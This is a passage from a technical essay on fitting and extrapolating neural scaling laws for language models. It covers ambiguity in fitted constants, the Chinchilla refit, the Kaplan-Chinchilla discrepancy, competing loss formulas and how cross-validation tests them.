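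Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, use differences of this kind to remove the floor and find good starting constants for a fit. They also explain why adding power-law terms is risky. A power law in x is an exponential in ln x, so fitting a sum of power laws means separating a sum of exponentials, and terms with similar exponents are nearly indistinguishable over a narrow range. On the Pythia models, a form with three constants had an average error of 5.89% on held-out runs, compared with 33.4% for a form with five terms.

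Estimating the floor well takes training runs whose loss comes close to it. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) calls the floor the hardest constant to identify, because those runs need a large model, a large dataset and a large number of processed tokens all at once, which makes them the most expensive part of the grid. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren show that the forecast band widens with distance from the data even when the floor is held fixed. They note that estimating the floor adds uncertainty, which is tied to the uncertainty in the other constants.

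*Small-Scale Experiments* shows the effect with real models. It fitted the same scaling law to several independent samples of 128 runs, with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart beyond it, because the estimated floors differed widely from sample to sample. Assumptions about the floor can also change which model design looks better. The paper compared two transformer designs: pre-norm, which places normalization layers before the network's main operations, and post-norm, which places them after. When each design had its own floor, post-norm appeared to win eventually, beyond the sizes tested. When they shared a floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. The paper favored pre-norm, partly because it did better near the data, where the fits are most reliable.

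### Model size and data that grow together

The additive formula has a further trade-off, between its model-size term and its data term. Many teams train every model at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, often about 20. Suppose both exponents are 0.3. Putting D = 20N into the formula gives

L = E + (A + 0.407B)·N^(−0.3)

The runs determine only the sum in brackets. Raising B by 100 and lowering A by 40.7 changes no prediction at 20 tokens per parameter, so no amount of data at that ratio can distinguish the two settings. At 200 tokens per parameter, however, the same change lowers the predicted loss of a billion-parameter model by 0.04 nats.

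Real exponents are usually close but not equal, so the data can in principle separate A from B. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, prove that the fit's sensitivity to noise grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. They trained about 1,900 small models and compared ways of choosing the runs. Designs that didn't tie token count to model size by fixed ratios predicted held-out models better in 97.3% of comparisons, even against designs with twelve ratios.

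Kricheli and colleagues also screened 24 published designs, and 13 had too little spread in their ratios to pass. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. Most of the failures missed the threshold by less than a factor of four. Kricheli and colleagues treat these as fits that only weakly determine the split between A and B, rather than as unusable fits. The problem also matters less when the planned run has the same ratio as the fitted ones, since the forecast then depends only on the combined term.

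### The near-optimal set

Many settings of a formula's constants can fit the data almost equally well. The near-optimal set contains every setting whose in-sample error is within a small tolerance of the lowest possible. The statistician Leo Breiman named the existence of many good models with conflicting implications the Rashomon effect. *Ambiguous Fits*, published in October 2026 by Bruno Mlodozeniec of the University of Cambridge and Spencer Frei of Google DeepMind, measures this effect in scaling laws.

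The usual way to fit the additive formula is multi-start fitting, which Hoffmann and colleagues used. It begins with a grid of 4,500 combinations of starting values, made from five values for the floor, six each for A and B, and five for each exponent. From each combination, a local search algorithm adjusts the constants to lower the in-sample error until it can lower it no further. The researcher keeps the result with the lowest error.

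Mlodozeniec and Frei point to two gaps in this procedure. First, the error surface has many dips, and the procedure does not show whether the best dip found is the deepest, or how much deeper another might be. Second, it returns only one setting, even if settings far away fit just as well. The grid and the software's default options can affect which one it returns.

They replace it with a branch-and-bound search, which rules out whole regions of settings at once. The search relies on a change of variables. Raising the floor or the size of a power-law term raises every predicted loss, but raising an exponent a lowers predictions for the larger runs. If a is replaced with r = e^(−a) and each run's inputs are measured relative to the smallest in the data, raising any constant never lowers a predicted loss.

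1. Choose a range for each constant. Together the ranges form a box that contains every setting under consideration.
2. Calculate the predicted loss for each run at the box's lowest corner and at its highest. Every setting in the box predicts something between those two values.
3. Compare that interval with the measured loss. If the measurement lies outside it, every setting in the box misses by at least the distance to the nearer end. Combining these unavoidable misses over all the runs gives a lower bound on the error of anything in the box.
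4. Record the best individual setting tested so far.
5. Take the box with the smallest lower bound and cut it in half along its widest side. Calculate new bounds for the halves and discard any half whose lower bound is no better than the best setting's error.
6. Repeat step 5 until the best setting's error is within the chosen tolerance of the smallest remaining lower bound.

In the four-point example, one box contains the settings with a floor between 1 and 1.5 and a power-law term at x = 1 between 1 and 2. These settings predict a loss of at most 3.5 for the first run, but the measured loss was 4.0. Each one misses by at least 0.5 nats, whatever its exponent, so the search can discard them all without trying any.

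A second version of the search finds the range of forecasts. To find the highest forecast, it works first on the box that allows the highest predicted loss at the target compute and discards boxes that can't contain a near-optimal setting. It stops when the leading box lies entirely inside the near-optimal set, to within a small tolerance. The same search, working first on the box that allows the lowest predicted loss, finds the lowest forecast. No near-optimal setting inside the chosen ranges can then predict a loss outside these two limits.

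### How far near-optimal fits disagree

Mlodozeniec and Frei first tested the effect on ten artificial losses between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOPs, with 2% noise. They fitted a power law with a floor from two different starting points and got two curves whose in-sample errors differed by less than 0.12%. A branch-and-bound search showed that the better curve's error was within 0.02% of the lowest possible. At 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, 300 times the largest run, the curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Across all fits within 1% of the best, the predicted loss at that scale ranged from 0.12 to 0.24.

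The data were deliberately ambiguous, so 74.6 is a demonstration, not a typical figure. The true curve joined two power laws at about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, with exponents of 0.47 below the join and 0.33 above it, and had no floor. The fitted formula can imitate this slowing only by adding a floor. Extending the true curve to 3 × 10²³ FLOPs gives a loss of about 0.045, well below the whole range of near-optimal forecasts. A certified range covers every good fit of one formula, but it doesn't account for true curves that the formula can't express.

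The second test used four published sets of runs: 149 from Apple, 81 from Delphi, 123 from the Chinchilla study and 133 from Meta's Llama 3 report. Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the additive formula to each set by the multi-start method, using 3,125 starting points. They then looked for other settings that fitted the runs at least as well, and picked those with the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest compute, with 20 tokens per parameter. For a given target loss, the compute required under these settings differed by factors of 14 to 146.

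Some of that spread comes from poor optimization. The multi-start fits had in-sample errors between 2% and 180% above the minimum, depending on the set of runs, so a curve could sometimes fit at least as well as the standard fit and still be far from the best. Denser grids of starting points usually found better fits, which narrowed the spread, though on the Llama 3 runs a grid of only 32 starting points beat the grid of 3,125. The paper doesn't show how much of the 14-to-146-fold range better optimization would remove.

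The ranges for the four real sets may, however, be too narrow. Mlodozeniec and Frei lacked the computing power to certify them with five constants and such small tolerances, because the worst-case amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of constants. They instead used a local search from 20 starting points, which can miss more extreme settings. They also treated each set of losses as fixed, although retraining the models from different random starting points would give slightly different losses and a different near-optimal set.

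The curves would be closer together at ten times the largest run than at 300 times, but 300 is a realistic distance, since Delphi's forecast went 333 times beyond its fitted runs and missed by 0.2%. Delphi is also one of the four sets with a wide range of near-optimal forecasts. A wide range means that in-sample error alone didn't single out the chosen forecast, which can still be accurate. Gaps in compute also look larger than gaps in loss. In the two-curve example, one curve needed eight times as much compute as the other to reach a loss of 2.1, but the curves differed by only 6% in loss at x = 1,000,000.

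### Why confidence intervals come out too narrow

Researchers often use a bootstrap to get a confidence interval for a scaling law. They draw a new dataset at random from their own runs, allowing repeats, and fit the formula again. They do this thousands of times and take the interval from the spread of the results. Because every refit uses the same formula, the interval, like the range estimates in the previous section, does not account for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

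More data can make a researcher more confident in the wrong curve. If the researcher fits a power law without a floor to the logarithms of the four losses in the example, the standard 95% interval for the loss at x = 1,000,000 runs from 0.88 to 2.06, with the true value, 2.06, right at its edge. If the researcher repeats every run twice more and gets the same losses, the interval shrinks to between 1.22 and 1.48, far from the true value. The width of a conformal interval comes from errors on runs left out of the fit, so the formula doesn't have to be right, but those runs do have to resemble the one being forecast.

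The calculation can go wrong even within a single formula. The best-known case is the Chinchilla study, in which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated how fast the best model size grows with compute. They reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for this exponent, which is b/(a + b) in the additive formula. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the result. They had no access to the original losses, so they took the data from a figure in the paper, reading each run's position and converting its colour into a loss accurate to about 0.01. This gave them 245 of the more than 400 runs. They left out five with unusually high losses, which had the fewest tokens per parameter, and refitted the formula to the rest.

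| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the refit | Refit with the five outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 | 1.89 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 | 463 |
| a | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 | 0.345 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 | 12,530 |
| b | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 | 0.452 |
| b/(a + b) | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.018 | 0.567 |

The standard error of 0.018 implies an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times as wide as the one Hoffmann and colleagues reported. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would require about 600,000 training runs. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, later extracted the data from the same figure more precisely and got an interval about 0.045 wide.

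The narrow interval had a numerical cause. One of the Chinchilla study's lead authors explained that the team had averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which made the quantity being minimized so small that the search algorithm stopped before it reached the best constants. The same thing happened in every bootstrap refit, so the constants hardly moved from their starting values and the refits seemed to agree. Sun and Xiao reproduced the narrow interval by starting each refit from the finished fit.

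Refitting the same additive formula widened the Chinchilla interval 50-fold and changed the recommended number of training tokens per parameter. The original constants implied about 70 for a model of Chinchilla's size, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla with 20. The refitted constants give about 20. Because the formula stayed the same, the Chinchilla interval doesn't show what happens when researchers trust one formula too much.

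The two sets of constants also give different predictions for larger models. For Chinchilla itself, the original fit predicts a loss of 1.92 and the refit 1.97. Under the original constants, a model with about twelve times Chinchilla's parameters and training tokens, and so about 145 times its compute, would reach 1.80. Under the refit, no model would reach 1.80, because the loss has a floor of 1.82. The refit matches the recovered runs much better, so the two curves are not equally good fits. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted the formula to the same recovered data and also got a floor of 1.82.

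The refit also shows that, in real data, each constant can vary a good deal if the others change with it, but changing one alone spoils the fit. The published paper rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, a change of a quarter of b's standard error. That rounding inflates the data term by about 13% at 10¹¹ tokens and accounts for most of the published formula's poor fit.

Adding back the five outliers raises the floor and the exponent b together, as in the two-curve example, while B grows sixfold and its standard error reaches 61,650. Leaving out five of the 245 runs therefore lowered the floor by 0.07, more than twice its bootstrap standard error. It also lowered the ratio b/(a + b), which sets how to divide a budget between model size and tokens, from 0.567 to 0.513, or about three standard errors. (Besiroglu and colleagues print 0.512 for the ratio with the outliers included, but the constants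 in the same table give 0.567.) The best division becomes more uncertain further from the data: at 10²⁶ FLOPs, even the refit without the outliers is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

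## How the formulas of published scaling laws were chosen

Besiroglu and colleagues changed Chinchilla's constants but kept its formula. Most researchers likewise start from an existing formula. *(Mis)Fitting* reviewed 51 papers and found that many use one of two published formulas unchanged, while others adapt one to their own question. Few teams start with a long list of basis functions and keep whichever fit best.

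Researchers have chosen formulas for a range of reasons, as seven examples show. The two standard formulas come from Kaplan and colleagues and from Hoffmann and colleagues. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) added bends to the curve, and *Predictable Scale* (2025) introduced a longer formula, Farseer. Three more appeared in 2026, in Caballero, Jaini and colleagues' *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, in *Skaling*, and in *Practical Scaling Laws*.

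| Formula | Fitted constants | Main reason for its shape |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan (2020) | 4 | expected behaviour, based on power laws measured separately for N and D |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 5 | theory that splits error into three parts |
| Broken (2022) | 3, plus 3 per bend | flexibility, then a test on held-out runs |
| Farseer (2025) | 9 | fit to a measured loss surface, then extrapolation |
| Unified (2026) | varies with inputs and bends | eight required properties, then held-out runs |
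| Skaling (2026) | 6 | a measured interaction between N and D, then held-out runs |
| Saturating (2026) | 8 | six limiting cases, then held-out runs |

### The two standard formulas

Kaplan and colleagues' formula for model size and data together is

L = [(N₀/N)^(a/b) + D₀/D]^b

where N₀ and D₀ are constants that set the scale. With unlimited tokens the second term vanishes and the loss becomes (N₀/N)^a, a pure power law in model size. With unlimited parameters it becomes (D₀/D)^b. The exponents a and b are the 0.076 and 0.095 that the team had measured for each input, so the formula joins two straight lines that were already on the page. According to *(Mis)Fitting*, Kaplan and colleagues derived it from three behaviours that they expected of a scaling law, one of which requires N and D to enter unequally. It has no floor.

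Chinchilla's formula, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, comes from splitting a predictor's expected error, or risk, into a floor (E), a penalty for limited model size (A/N^a) and a penalty for limited data (B/D^b). Caballero and colleagues trace the formula to an earlier, 2019 paper by Rosenfeld and others.

The decomposition explains why there are three terms, but adding them in this way is a substantial assumption, because it means that the same extra data lower the predicted loss by the same amount for every model. With Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, doubling the training tokens from 1.4 trillion lowers the predicted loss by about 0.03 nats, whether the model has a billion parameters or a trillion. In Kaplan's formula, the outer exponent makes the benefit depend on the model's size.

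### The reversal over model size and data

Both teams used their runs to answer a practical question: with a compute budget C, how large should the model be? Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law to the best model size at each budget and got

N = 1.6 billion × (C / 8.64 × 10¹⁹)^0.88

After correcting for the large batches in their runs, Kaplan and colleagues lowered the exponent relating optimal model size to compute to 0.73, and the leading constant to 1.3 billion. Both the original and corrected formulas imply that most of a growing compute budget should go into a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, which makes the exponent 0.5, and their rule of thumb was 20 training tokens per parameter.

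These rules are far apart at Chinchilla's budget, 5.88 × 10²³ operations. The figures follow from the formulas and C ≈ 6ND.

| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, exponent 0.88 | 3.8 trillion | 26 billion | 0.007 |
| Kaplan, corrected to 0.73 | 820 billion | 120 billion | 0.15 |
| Chinchilla, exponent 0.5 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Kaplan and colleagues' models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained on up to 23 billion tokens, so the largest training run took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. Chinchilla's training compute was nearly 3,000 times larger. Developers did not follow the rule that far, but they did train large models on relatively little data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher at roughly one to two tokens per parameter.

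Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training one large model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher and three other models of 175 to 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, which was more than seven points above Gopher's score. The run showed that their rule was better than Kaplan's, but not why Kaplan's had failed. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule, because Kaplan and colleagues had not tailored it to each token budget.

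Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, looked for the cause of the discrepancy with over 900 training runs. They trained 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. They copied the main features of Kaplan's set-up and recovered a similar rule, then corrected the set-up one step at a time. At every stage they fitted the same kind of power law from compute budget to best model size.

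| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | R² | Exponent, RefinedWeb | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.998 | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Last layer counted | 0.699 | 0.998 | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.603 | 0.994 | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size | 0.518 | 0.998 | 0.497 | 0.997 |

(R² is the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.)

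The first correction changed how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the network's last layer, which turns its internal state into a probability for each token, when calculating both model size and compute. Without that layer, the count is about 10% off for the larger models and about 90% off for the smallest.

The second change was to warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the best training run for many small models. Those models had to process more tokens than they needed to finish warmup. At small budgets, the best choice therefore seemed to be a small model trained on a lot of data, and the best model size appeared to rise steeply as budgets grew.

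The third factor was tuning. With a fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens per weight update, a small model got only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues instead set the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size.

The learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected of causing the discrepancy, had little effect on the exponent. Adding a tailored decay after the warmup correction lowered it only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final set-up reached 0.50 with no decay.

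So almost all of the error came from the runs and the way Kaplan and colleagues counted them, rather than from the power-law form. On RefinedWeb, the corrections lowered the exponent by 0.338, of which the last layer accounts for 0.129, warmup for 0.104 and tuning for 0.105, though these shares might differ if the corrections were made in another order. The corrected exponent is within 0.003 of 0.5. The same power law, fitted to the corrected runs, also predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's at Chinchilla's budget, which was more than 20,000 times the largest budget in the fit.

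On RefinedWeb, the wrong rule fitted its runs slightly better than the right one, with an R² of 0.999 against 0.997, and the 95% interval for its exponent, 0.82 to 0.85, was far from 0.5. Testing more functional forms on Kaplan's runs would not have helped, because every form would have been fitted to the same badly trained small models. Porian and colleagues point out that all three faults shrink as models grow. The faults therefore mainly distort the low-compute end of the curve, which is where a forecast starts.

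Another fault of Kaplan's loss formula is that it has no floor. Porian and colleagues attribute the near-perfect straight line in Kaplan's losses partly to the undercounted compute and partly to compute budgets too small for the loss to approach its floor. In their own runs, a power law with a floor extrapolated well after they tuned the optimizer but poorly in the other set-ups.

### The parabola method

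Chinchilla's rule has a weakness of its own, in the method that most followers copied. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size in three ways. The third fits the additive formula directly. The second, which DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon have all used since, avoids that formula:

1. Fix a compute budget and train models of several sizes with it, so that larger models see fewer tokens.
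2. Plot loss against the logarithm of model size, fit a parabola and take its lowest point as the best size.
3. Repeat for other budgets, then fit a power law through the lowest points and extend it.

With five budgets, this means fitting 17 constants, three for each parabola and two for the power law, but every step is a simple linear fit.

Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, tested the method on noise-free losses calculated from the additive formula. It recovered the right answer when the exponents for size and data were equal, but not with Chinchilla's published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28. Those exponents make the true curve asymmetric, because loss rises faster when the model is too small than when it is too large. A parabola is symmetric, so its lowest point falls at slightly too large a model, and so at too few tokens. The shift is the same at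 every budget, so the power law has the right slope but the wrong intercept.

This error is small for Chinchilla's constants. When extrapolated from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ operations, the method gave a token count 5.1% too low if the model sizes at each budget ranged from one-sixteenth of the best size to 16 times it, and 0.3% too low if they ranged from half to double the best size. With more unequal exponents, 0.46 and 0.15, the widest range gave a 23% error.

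A narrow range has the opposite drawback. A team has to guess the best size before it trains anything, and an off-centre guess causes the largest errors when the range is narrow. If the guess drifts further off as budgets grow, the slope is wrong too, so the error increases with the distance of extrapolation. Czech and colleagues simulated a drift to three times the true optimum and, with the unequal exponents, got errors of up to 35%.

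Czech and colleagues then applied the method to runs that they read off a figure in Meta's Llama 3 report. At 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the budget of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, the method gave a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the additive formula did. If the direct fit is right, training with that many tokens would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million. The curve's lopsidedness explains little of this waste, since Llama 3's two exponents are nearly equal. Most of it came from budgets where the model sizes were to one side of the optimum or the curve was almost flat. When they removed those budgets and points, the two methods nearly agreed. On the Chinchilla runs, the apparent waste was larger, at 37.9% before such filtering and 12.5% after.

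These percentages measure the difference between two fits, since nobody trained the alternative models. The constants in the direct fit are also ambiguous, so part of the difference could come from error in the direct fit.

### Formulas with more bends

A power law with a floor can only flatten in one particular way. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* proposed a chain of power laws with smooth joins. With one join, or break, it is

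L = E + B·x^(−c)·[1 + (x^s/d)^(1/f)]^(−f)

where x is a single input, such as compute. Well before the break the square bracket is close to 1, and the excess loss falls with exponent c. Well after it, the exponent is c + s. The break lies where x^s = d, and f sets how sharp it is. If f is negative (with its absolute value in the inner exponent), the curve flattens after the break instead of steepening, and can even rise. Each further break multiplies in another bracket with three more constants.

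The paper acknowledges that, with enough breaks, this formula can follow any smooth curve of one input. A good fit is therefore no evidence for the formula, so the paper had to test extrapolation separately, and it reports that the extrapolations were quite accurate. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) is more cautious and calls extrapolations from such formulas inherently uncertain.

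Other teams have borrowed the idea in simpler form. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, which compares training algorithms, adds a second power law to the first:

L = E + B·C^(−c) + G·C^(−g)

All the algorithms share one floor, and each has its own values for the other four constants. The paper justifies the extra term with earlier work on breaks and a simplified model of training in which the loss has this form. A sum of two power laws is more restricted than power laws joined at a break. Its curve can flatten but never steepen, because the term with the smaller exponent eventually dominates.

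Farseer lets all the constants in the data term vary with the size of the model:

L = F(N) + G(N)·D^(−H(N))

Farseer's formula for the loss is F(N) + G(N)/D^H(N). F, G and H each have the form exp(p·N^q + r) with their own p, q and r, so the formula has nine constants. For a model of fixed size, it is an ordinary power law in D with a floor. If G and H do not change with N, and p·N^q in F is small and shrinks as N grows, F(N) is approximately a constant plus a power law in N, and Farseer becomes almost the same as Chinchilla's formula. *Predictable Scale* defends Farseer by showing that it fits and extrapolates better than Chinchilla's formula.

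Farseer's nine constants are hard to fit, so any evaluation of the formula depends partly on the search used to fit them. *Skaling* tried several search algorithms, including Farseer's own, and still got larger errors inside the fitting range than with Chinchilla's formula, which has five constants. *Practical Scaling Laws* started its search from 200 random points for Farseer and from 30 for the other formulas.

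Caballero and colleagues extended the broken formula to any number of inputs, including training steps, repeated data and learning rate. In its simplest case, with two inputs and no breaks, ceiling or overfitting, their formula is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/(N^g·D^h)

which is Chinchilla's formula with an added joint term. The full version puts breaks in each term, caps the loss at a worst value, and adds an opposing force that can make the loss rise again. Its structure comes from eight required properties. For example, each input varied on its own should trace a broken power law, and when one input is scarce and the others are plentiful, the loss should approach a limit that depends on the scarce input alone.

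They tested the full formula against three simpler versions that lack some of the required properties, and proved that all four can approximate the same curves given enough breaks. The full formula still extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image-classification tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Since it is no more flexible than the others when they have enough breaks, its advantage must come from what it rules out or from which breaks a search finds with limited data.

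They also chose the number of breaks sensibly, by setting aside some of the fitting runs and keeping the number that best predicted them. No remaining run was larger than a set-aside run in every input. They then refitted the constants to all the fitting runs from 20 random starts and kept the fit with the lowest error on those runs. Even in a noise-free simulation, they could extrapolate past a break only if some of the fitted points lay close enough to it, a limit that applies to any formula.

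### One extra exponent

*Skaling*, a paper from Meta, began by checking the assumption that model size and data act separately. If they do, the benefit of extra data is the same at every model size, so the mixed derivative of the loss with respect to N and D is zero. The team estimated this derivative across a public grid of 404 runs, the one behind Farseer, without assuming any scaling law. It was different from zero throughout and mostly negative, which means that extra data help larger models more. Their formula is

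L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E

When k is 1, this formula is the same as Chinchilla's. When k is below 1, the mixed derivative is negative, as it is in the data. The outer exponent comes from Kaplan's formula, where it also determines how the inner terms decay, but here it is a free parameter.

The main test simulates a developer who can do only low-compute runs. The team sorted Farseer's runs into 14 groups by tokens per parameter and held out the eight runs in each group that used the most compute, 112 in total. They fitted each formula once to all the other runs and used it to predict the held-out ones.

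| Formula | Average error, all 112 runs | Error at 10–40 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Skaling | 0.60% | 0.88% |
| Farseer | 0.80% | 1.20% |
| Separate power law for each group | 0.99% | 0.77% |
| Chinchilla | 2.34% | 3.47% |

Chinchilla's formula fitted the interior of the grid with an R² of 0.995, but it did worst at ratios of 10 to 40, which include the ratio its rule recommends. A separate power law with a floor did slightly better than Skaling at those ratios, but it cannot be used to compare ratios.

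How much the extra exponent helps depends on the runs. On seven still larger runs, with up to 25 billion parameters, Skaling's error was 2.31% and Chinchilla's was 2.46%. On three large runs from Meta's own grid, Skaling's error was 0.70% and Chinchilla's was 5.17%. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on both grids, but between 0.77 and 0.90 on a set of code-trained models and on the original Chinchilla runs, where the two formulas were about equally accurate.

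The extra exponent also changes the estimated best way to divide a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. On Farseer's runs, Skaling's best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as compute grows, as in Kaplan's old rule but much more slowly, and the model-free estimates show the same trend. Chinchilla's formula keeps the ratio almost constant, and ten times beyond the data the two formulas' ratios differ about tenfold. On Meta's grid, however, Skaling's ratio rises with compute. Correcting Kaplan's runs showed why that rule was wrong, but an exponent of 0.5 that is correct for one set of models may not be correct for another.

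### Arguments from limiting cases

Researchers can also judge a formula by what it predicts when an input goes to zero or infinity. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Christopher Bryant and Hao Liu of the company Arena Physica list six such cases and find that Chinchilla's formula fails five.

A model with almost no parameters, data or training can do no better than guess, and uniform guessing among V possible tokens gives a loss of ln V, or 10.37 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000. In Chinchilla's formula, the loss instead goes to infinity as parameters or data approach zero. With the published constants, the data term alone is 59 nats for 1,000 tokens, and below about a million tokens the formula predicts a higher loss than guessing would give.

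The next two cases concern a huge model with limited data. A large enough network can overfit, memorizing its training text and getting worse on new text. In Chinchilla's formula, overfitting cannot occur because the loss always falls as N rises. The formula also doesn't distinguish new text from repeated text. In the sixth case, every input is unlimited and the loss reaches its floor, as Chinchilla's formula predicts.

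Bryant and Liu's replacement is

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = p/N^a + q/T^b + r·N^g/D^d

L₀ is the loss from guessing, calculated rather than fitted. T is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats, and D now counts only distinct tokens. The three terms of h stand for too small a model, too little training and overfitting. The loss approaches L₀ as h grows, because h/(1 + h) approaches 1, and it approaches E as h shrinks to zero.

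The formula approximately reduces to Chinchilla's, with A = (L₀ − E)·p and B = (L₀ − E)·q, when the model sees each token once, overfitting is negligible, and h is at most about 0.1. At h = 0.05, the losses predicted by the two formulas differ by about 0.02 nats.

These limits rule out bad formulas for small or repetitive datasets, but they give little help in choosing a curve for a larger run with plenty of fresh data. For such runs, both formulas approach a constant floor, but it is uncertain how high the floor is and how fast the loss falls toward it. Other formulas also meet these limits. For example, replacing h/(1 + h) with 1 − e^(−h) worked about as well.

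The guarantee can also fail once the formula is fitted, because the overfitting term grows with model size only if g is above zero. In Bryant and Liu's fit to a physics-simulation dataset, g was zero to three decimal places, so the fitted curve keeps falling however large the model gets, as Chinchilla's does. On the recovered Chinchilla runs, g was 0.013. A better argument for the formula is its accuracy on held-out runs, where it had the lowest error in 16 of 18 comparisons.

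### What papers report about their choices

Most papers give readers much less information than these do. Of the 51 papers surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting*, 45 state a numerical scaling law, but only 28 describe how it was fitted, 19 provide analysis code and 17 release scores or trained models. Authors' reasons for choosing a formula include intuition, earlier results, and the code and data they already had. Most papers do not report any meaningful validation. In those that do, the authors mainly train models a few orders of magnitude larger and compare the results with the curve.

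The survey's refits show how much the unreported choices matter. Fitting only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave an optimum below 18 at budgets above 10²² operations, while fitting only runs with at least 22 gave an optimum above 22. The starting constants also mattered. On the recovered Chinchilla runs, a search that started from Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants ended almost where it began and missed the better fit.

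This practice is still safer than an open search over basis functions. A team that can combine any powers and logarithms of x will eventually select something like the quadratic in the four-run example, which turned upward just past the last run. The published formulas fall steadily towards a floor, or towards zero in Kaplan's case, except where they deliberately allow for overfitting or non-monotone breaks. Several also contain Chinchilla's formula as a special case, so a new term can be tested against a known baseline.

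A short list of formulas does not help teams set the constants, which they still do by minimizing in-sample error. Even Caballero and colleagues, who used larger runs to choose the number of breaks, set the final constants this way. All the ambiguity between the floor and the exponent therefore remains.

Researchers across the field are also carrying out a slower search for formulas. They have now used Farseer's runs to test Farseer, Skaling and the saturating formula, and have used the Chinchilla runs in even more papers. Researchers know how earlier formulas failed on those runs before they propose their own, so a public holdout gradually becomes part of the data that shaped the formula. Each of the three 2026 papers reports that its own formula extrapolates best overall, but none tests its formula against the other two.

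## Cross-validation compared with holding out the largest runs

Researchers who fit scaling laws measure each network's loss on text that the network did not train on, and they often call the result "held-out" loss. Readers may take this to mean that the scaling law has passed a test on new data. Suppose a team trains 50 networks, scores each one on a million fresh tokens, and fits a curve to the 50 losses. The losses are fair measurements of the networks, but the gap between the curve and the losses is still in-sample error, because the team fitted the curve to those losses. Scoring the networks on a billion tokens would make each loss more precise but would not test the curve. To test it, the team has to leave whole runs out of the fit and then predict their losses. The choice of runs to leave out affects what the test can show.

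### Random cross-validation

Many teams use k-fold cross-validation. With five folds, it works like this:

1. Shuffle the runs and deal them into five equal groups.
2. Fit the formula to four of the groups and predict the losses in the fifth.
3. Repeat until every group has been left out once.
4. Average the errors over all the runs.

Using as many groups as there are runs gives leave-one-out cross-validation.

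Cross-validation catches a curve that fits the noise, because the noise in a left-out run had no influence on the fit. Unlike AIC, it does not require the team to know the noise level or count the curve's constants. But it assumes that the run to be predicted resembles the fitted ones, and the run the team wants to forecast is larger than all of them. The left-out runs are a random sample of the existing runs, so their average error estimates how well the curve would predict another run from the same mix of sizes.

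Random cross-validation tests interpolation almost entirely, because hardly any of the left-out runs are larger than all the runs used to fit the curve. A left-out run is above the fitted range only if every larger run is in the same group. This is always true of the largest run, but only about one time in five for the second largest and one time in 25 for the third. On average, about 1.25 runs are above it, however many the team has trained. That is about half a percent of the 245 recovered Chinchilla runs, and even those few lie just past the edge of the fitted data.

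Cross-validation is an even weaker test when one run supplies several data points. *(Mis)Fitting* notes that many studies use checkpoints, the states of a network saved during training, as extra points, and that Hoffmann and colleagues used the last 15% of theirs. A random split can leave out one checkpoint and keep its neighbours from the same run. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu took about 100 checkpoints from each combination of model size and dataset size in a digit-recognition task, roughly 10,000 points in all. For every formula they tried on this task, the five-fold error was within 0.001 of the in-sample error, even when both were as high as 0.78. With so many points and at most nine constants, the formulas fitted almost no noise for cross-validation to detect.

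### Holding out the largest runs

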